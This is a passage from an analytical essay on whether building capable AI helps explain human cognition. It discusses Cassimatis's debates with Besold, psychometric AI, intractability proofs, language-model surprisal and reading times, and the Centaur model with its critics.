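They also disagreed about how early AI researchers worked. Cassimatis argued that AI researchers had not originally worked like normal scientists. His example was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for holding typed conversations about a simulated world of blocks, which he said had appeared without the experiments or proofs that researchers now have to provide. Besold pointed out that Winograd's dissertation did compare SHRDLU with other programs and included some rudimentary performance figures. He added that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had collected and analyzed many people's reports of their own thinking as a basis for their General Problem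 Solver.

Newell and Simon's work is a better historical example than Winograd's, because detailed data helped them write a program in the first place. The comparisons in Winograd's dissertation do not show that scientific standards had much to do with SHRDLU's success.

Cassimatis saw "science envy" in AI's later adoption of scientific standards, whereas Besold welcomed the change. Besold quoted a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote that AI had "finally come firmly under the scientific method". Wang and Goertzel quoted the same textbook on the field's new rigor, but they also described the opposing view that this rigor had slowed AI's conceptual and practical progress. They were closer to Cassimatis on this point.

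Cassimatis also rejected proofs that a program is correct or optimal as measures of human-level intelligence, because people fall short of those standards. Besold agreed that people fall short, but he blamed the particular standards rather than measurement itself. Researchers could develop theories of rationality that fit human performance better, or they could compare a program's scores directly with people's. Under the second approach, a program would not lose marks for imperfect logic if the people who took the same test also reasoned imperfectly.

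Cassimatis also complained that researchers in psychology and neuroscience usually study one isolated ability, which may not be crucial to intelligence, and average their results over many people. Besold accepted both observations but denied that they make the findings useless. He argued that an average also describes a possible individual, and that researchers can use it to predict how a particular person will behave by taking that person's circumstances into account.

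This is his weakest argument. Suppose half the people in an experiment solve a problem in two seconds by remembering the answer, and the other half take ten seconds to calculate it. The average is six seconds, but nobody takes six seconds, and a program designed to match that average might use a method that nobody uses. Newell warned psychologists about this in 1973. Researchers can avoid the mistake by looking at individual results as well as the average, so it is a reason to do psychology more carefully rather than to abandon its standards.

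### Measuring machines with human tests

Besold's own proposal was psychometric AI, which judges programs by the tests psychologists use to measure human abilities. Bringsjord's *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), the introduction to a special journal issue on the subject, describes the aim as building systems that perform at least solidly on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. These include tests of creativity and mechanical ability as well as IQ tests.

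Bringsjord traced the idea to Newell, who had suggested that his single program for many tasks might take a standard intelligence test such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The test's questions range widely. In one part, the examiner might ask why car tires are made of rubber and not plastic.

The word "all" matters in Bringsjord's definition. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY could solve the geometric puzzles found in some IQ tests but could do nothing else. Another program in the special issue, Peter Turney's PairClass, did better than the average human on the synonym questions of TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. A person who does well on such questions probably knows English well in other ways, which is why the test is useful. Nobody can assume this about a program, so a test that psychologists have validated on people may measure something different in a machine.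 Using a wide range of tests reduces this problem but does not remove it, because each test has the same weakness.

Cassimatis was much closer to this position than Besold's reply suggests. In a paper in the same special issue, he and his colleague Perrin Bignoli supported judging AI by tests and recommended simulated environments they called microcosms. The tests they discussed concerned children's thinking. Besold himself noted that Cassimatis had close ties to this kind of research.

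Both men therefore wanted to measure machines against people, and both rejected perfect logic as the standard. They differed over how much freedom researchers should have from the other standards of science, and probably over which tests to trust. The main weakness of Cassimatis's early tests is that the program's designer wrote them, a problem that validated human tests avoid. But psychologists designed the validated tests to compare people with one another, so they may leave out abilities that almost everyone has. For example, any adult knows that an object still exists after it goes behind a screen, so psychologists have no reason to include a question about it in an intelligence test for adults. Cassimatis's scenarios test that kind of knowledge directly.

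## Whether capable AI explains the mind

Cassimatis based his argument on the fact that no known program had human-level intelligence. AI researchers have since built programs with many of the abilities that earlier ones lacked, but it is less clear how much anyone has learned about human thought from them.

### Programs that now do the job

Current AI assistants can do what Cassimatis asked of his scheduling assistant. A user can mention that the dentist has canceled and ask what is left on Thursday, and the assistant can ask for clarification if the request is unclear. These assistants run on language models, which are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text.

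Cassimatis's definition of human-level intelligence is more demanding, because a machine has to match people across all the situations they deal with. According to *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, for example, large vision models trained to classify images were worse than people at perceiving the three-dimensional shape of objects. Newer models that learned from several views of the same scene matched human accuracy. But the definition requires one program to handle all these situations, and a specialized vision model cannot also discuss a schedule.

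Nobody can test a program in every situation, so it is hard to establish whether any single program now meets the definition in full. But Cassimatis argued that modelers had nothing to choose between because no such program existed, and for many tasks they now do have a choice. For example, several companies sell models that can discuss a schedule. By his own reasoning, modelers should now use detailed data, such as reaction times and errors, to find out which of these programs, if any, works the way people do.

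He also expected the builders of such an assistant to have discovered powerful new ideas about intelligence. They discovered some, but mostly about how to train a network. Training sets the network's billions of adjustable numbers, and the builders do not know in any detail how the network picks the relevant fact out of everything it has learned. A language model is therefore good evidence that unintelligent parts can combine to hold a conversation, but it doesn't explain how they do it.

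### A theory of intelligence in general

Some researchers who share Cassimatis's interest in the intelligence problem think the answer should not be specific to people. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson (2014) cited his 2006 paper when they called for a general theory with human and computer intelligence as special cases. They complained that AI had moved too far from human intelligence and that cognitive science had stayed too close to its details. Their theory would describe how people think and what engineers should build, but leave out any feature of human thought that is just an accident of evolution.

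*Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2006), written for the same symposium as Cassimatis's paper, gives an example of how this might work. Many AI programs defined a concept by strict conditions that an object either met or did not. Psychologists had long since found that human categories are looser. Wang thought AI researchers should take this seriously because programs with strict definitions break down when they meet something their designers did not foresee. He favored copying people here because loose categories are useful to any system that has to cope with surprises.

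Capable AI should help researchers develop a theory of general intelligence that leaves out human peculiarities. When humans were the only example of general intelligence, researchers could hardly tell which of its features were essential. Now they can compare humans with language models. But the theory would answer only part of Cassimatis's question. He also wanted evidence that a program's mechanisms resemble people's, which a theory that omits human peculiarities cannot provide.

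### The argument from intractability

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues take a more hostile view in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a form of computation but deny that engineers can reproduce it in practice. They call the systems engineers do produce "decoys", which distort our picture of the mind when we treat them as models of it.

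They support this with a mathematical argument about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behavior. She can use any learning method and has as many perfect examples as she likes, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She needs to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

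Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors that would be human-like in s. If 2 of 10 possible behaviors are human-like, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by the margin ε(n). The margin can be small, but it must not shrink faster than every fraction of the form 1/n^d. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

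The proof compares her task with an abstract problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to say which. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could solve it as follows:

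1. Treat each string as a situation and each single bit as a behavior.
2. Run the learning method several times on these examples.
3. Test the resulting programs on new examples and keep the best one.
4. If it clearly beats guessing, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, meaning no method can solve it in a reasonable time as n grows. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist either.

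The intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance rests on a theorem in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). He proved that an efficient way to learn programs would yield efficient randomized methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) treated the closely related question of whether P equals NP as open, so the assumption that no such methods exist has not been refuted.

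But van Rooij and colleagues also wrote that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. The theorem does not show this, because a problem can be intractable even if the number of steps needed to solve it grows fairly slowly. Running times of 2^n and 2^√n steps both count as intractable, but for n = 100 the first is about 10^30 steps and the second is only about a thousand.

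The argument has a more serious problem. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the proof requires a method that can learn from almost any source of examples, not just from human behavior. Human behavior has a lot of structure; chess players, for example, usually make legal moves. A method could learn from examples like these and still fail on the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy added that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to sort photographs into categories, or even to tell dark images from bright ones, though they can do both.

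This objection seems to defeat the proof, though Guerzhoy did not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behavior mathematically and show that this behavior is hard to learn. Wang and colleagues would probably reject the proof for a different reason. They thought people do not follow one repeatable procedure for each kind of problem, so computational complexity theory is a poor guide to human thinking.

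Van Rooij and colleagues have a better case when they criticize "makeism", their name for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. They point out that a computer can sort a list by many procedures, and that brains, computers or even water pipes could carry out the same procedure. This supports the modelers' reply to Cassimatis. He is not quite a makeist, though, because he also asked for evidence about people's mechanisms.

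Van Rooij and colleagues would use AI differently, by stating precisely what the mind computes according to a theory and then working out whether any brain could compute it in the time available. Cassimatis informally raised the same kind of objection to Chomsky's grammars. This method can rule out a theory before anyone builds anything, but it cannot show that the theories it leaves standing are true.

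### Building first and explaining afterwards

Wilka Carvalho and Andrew Lampinen are closer to Cassimatis. In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, they argue that a theory of a mental ability should include both a model that performs the same range of natural tasks as people and behaves like them, and a simpler account of why the model behaves that way. Cassimatis asked mainly for the model. The simpler account has become more important because researchers now train models whose workings they do not understand.

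One of their examples shows how a capable model can settle a dispute about the brain. Neuroscientists disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Some found that damage to this region made the task harder when the objects were "complex", while others found no effect. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the old experiments through neural networks trained to recognize images. People needed the medial temporal lobe only for pictures where a network's representation was not enough to find the odd one out. The experimenters had used the word "complex" both for these pictures and for ones where it was enough.

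Cassimatis could fairly claim this as a success, because the researchers needed a program that could process the actual pictures. But they also needed data from people with brain damage to learn anything about the brain.

Other experiments show why good performance is not enough to explain the mind. Networks trained on a large collection of photographs tend to rely on texture more than people do. This rarely affects their performance on ordinary photographs, where a cat usually has both the shape and the fur of a cat. Robert Geirhos and colleagues exposed the difference with pictures that gave one object the texture of another.

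A reader of Lampinen's post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* objected that most researchers who study the mind and brain test particular properties of people who already have a lifetime of varied experience, rather than trying to build complete models, and that artificial pictures can be ideal for such tests. This is a fair defense of simple experiments, which Carvalho and Lampinen also want to keep. The argument is weaker when applied to simple models, because a model trained only on the experimenter's pictures lacks that lifetime of experience.

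### Reading times

Reading times provide a direct test of whether more capable programs are more like people. Readers tend to slow down at unexpected words. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model gives the word given the preceding text. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. Researchers first predict reading times from simpler facts, such as word length, and then check how much adding surprisal improves the prediction.

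Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, found that the better a model was at predicting the next word, the worse its surprisal matched people's reading times. They tested five models from one family and eight from another, and the pattern held within each family. The reading times came from two sets of data. In one, 181 people read stories word by word on a screen. In the other, an eye tracker recorded 10 people reading newspaper articles.

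The larger models especially underestimated how long people spend reading names. A model that has memorized much of the internet can predict most names well, including ones an ordinary reader may never have seen.

Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) challenged this conclusion in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and earlier studies had used only predictions from the last one. Kuribayashi and colleagues also extracted predictions from the layers before it. In large models, some of these matched human data as well as or better than predictions from small models. Earlier layers matched quick eye movements more closely, and later layers matched slower responses, including a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word.

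This suggests that a large model may contain something like human expectations even if its final answer goes beyond them. But large models have more layers, so a researcher who searches for the best-matching layer is more likely to find a good match by luck. Even a genuine match would not explain why people's expectations resemble a middle layer rather than the last one.

In *To Model Human Linguistic Prediction, Make LLMs Less Superhuman*, from the same year, Oh and Tal Linzen offered an explanation of the original finding. Language models store far more facts and phrases than people do, and they retain the words they have just processed much better. Oh and Linzen proposed giving models more humanlike memory. The ACT-R model of algebra already has a memory limit of this kind.

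These studies are evidence against the hope that a program will resemble people simply by becoming more capable. They are weaker evidence against Cassimatis's advice about what to do first. Oh and Linzen can suggest which abilities to limit because they already have models that predict words well.

### Centaur

By contrast, Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fitting a capable program directly to human data, as they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in tasks such as gambling, remembering and learning categories.

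The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen in training. At each step, the model used the instructions and the person's choices so far to assign a probability to each possible next choice. The negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's actual choice averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. Models that psychologists had designed for each task averaged 0.56, or about 57%, where a lower score is better.

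Centaur also did well when the researchers changed a task's story, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option gambling task.

Llama scored 0.58 before the extra training, almost as well as the specialized models. AI engineers who were not trying to model psychological experiments had come close to matching the psychologists at predicting the results. This supports Cassimatis's view that modelers should pay attention to AI. But Centaur did even better because of the kind of data fitting that he thought should wait.

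Critics tested whether Centaur works like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, gave it a test of memory for digits. People can usually repeat about seven, while Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give one particular answer. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices, so it seems to have relied partly on patterns in the transcripts that have little to do with understanding the task.

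Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) reported another weakness of Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. When Centaur had to do whole experiments by itself, its behavior differed systematically from people's. This is harder than predicting one choice at a time, because the model is no longer given a real person's previous choices. Similarly, someone can predict a friend's next chess move fairly well from the game so far but still be unable to play like that friend.

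These results fit a warning in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023). Researchers often infer that a model does what people do because its output correlates with human data. If that inference were sound, any clear difference from people should count just as strongly against the correlation, but researchers tend to respond by adjusting the model. Guest and Martin concluded that a good fit is necessary but not sufficient. A Radboud University news article about van Rooij and Guest's work makes a similar point with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them.

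Binz and colleagues wrote that the next step after predicting behavior was to turn Centaur into a unified theory of human cognition, and they gave a small example of how it could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used a second language model to generate a proposed rule, that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people had often followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighs both considerations predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

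This answers part of the criticism, because anyone can understand the revised rule and test it on new people. But the explanation is in the rule, and Centaur's contribution was to show that the first version had missed something. Carvalho and Lampinen similarly want models based on theories rather than opaque ones trained to reproduce experimental data, but they allow that opaque models may help researchers design experiments.

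### Cassimatis on language models

Cassimatis gave his own opinion of language models in his interview with Razib Khan, which probably took place between late 2023 and the middle of 2024. Khan wrote in his undated summary that more than a year had passed since the release of ChatGPT in the fall of 2022. He also listed the interview as related to a later episode, dated June 26, 2024 (Khan, 2024).

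According to the summary, Cassimatis suspected that language models might reach their limits very soon. He expected the excitement about them to fade, as it had for the chatbot ELIZA, the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-show winner Watson. He pointed out that ChatGPT had not replaced web search or revolutionized software engineering.

His claim about software was true at the time, but that soon changed. Many programmers now hand whole coding tasks to AI and check the results. The models did not soon reach their limits either. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's model o3 scored about 3% in May 2025, and later models have scored far higher.

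Cassimatis could reply that developers did not achieve this through next-word prediction alone, since they also trained the newer models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. He told Khan that he did not expect the next generation to see a revolutionary transformation of all life, and it is too early to judge that prediction.
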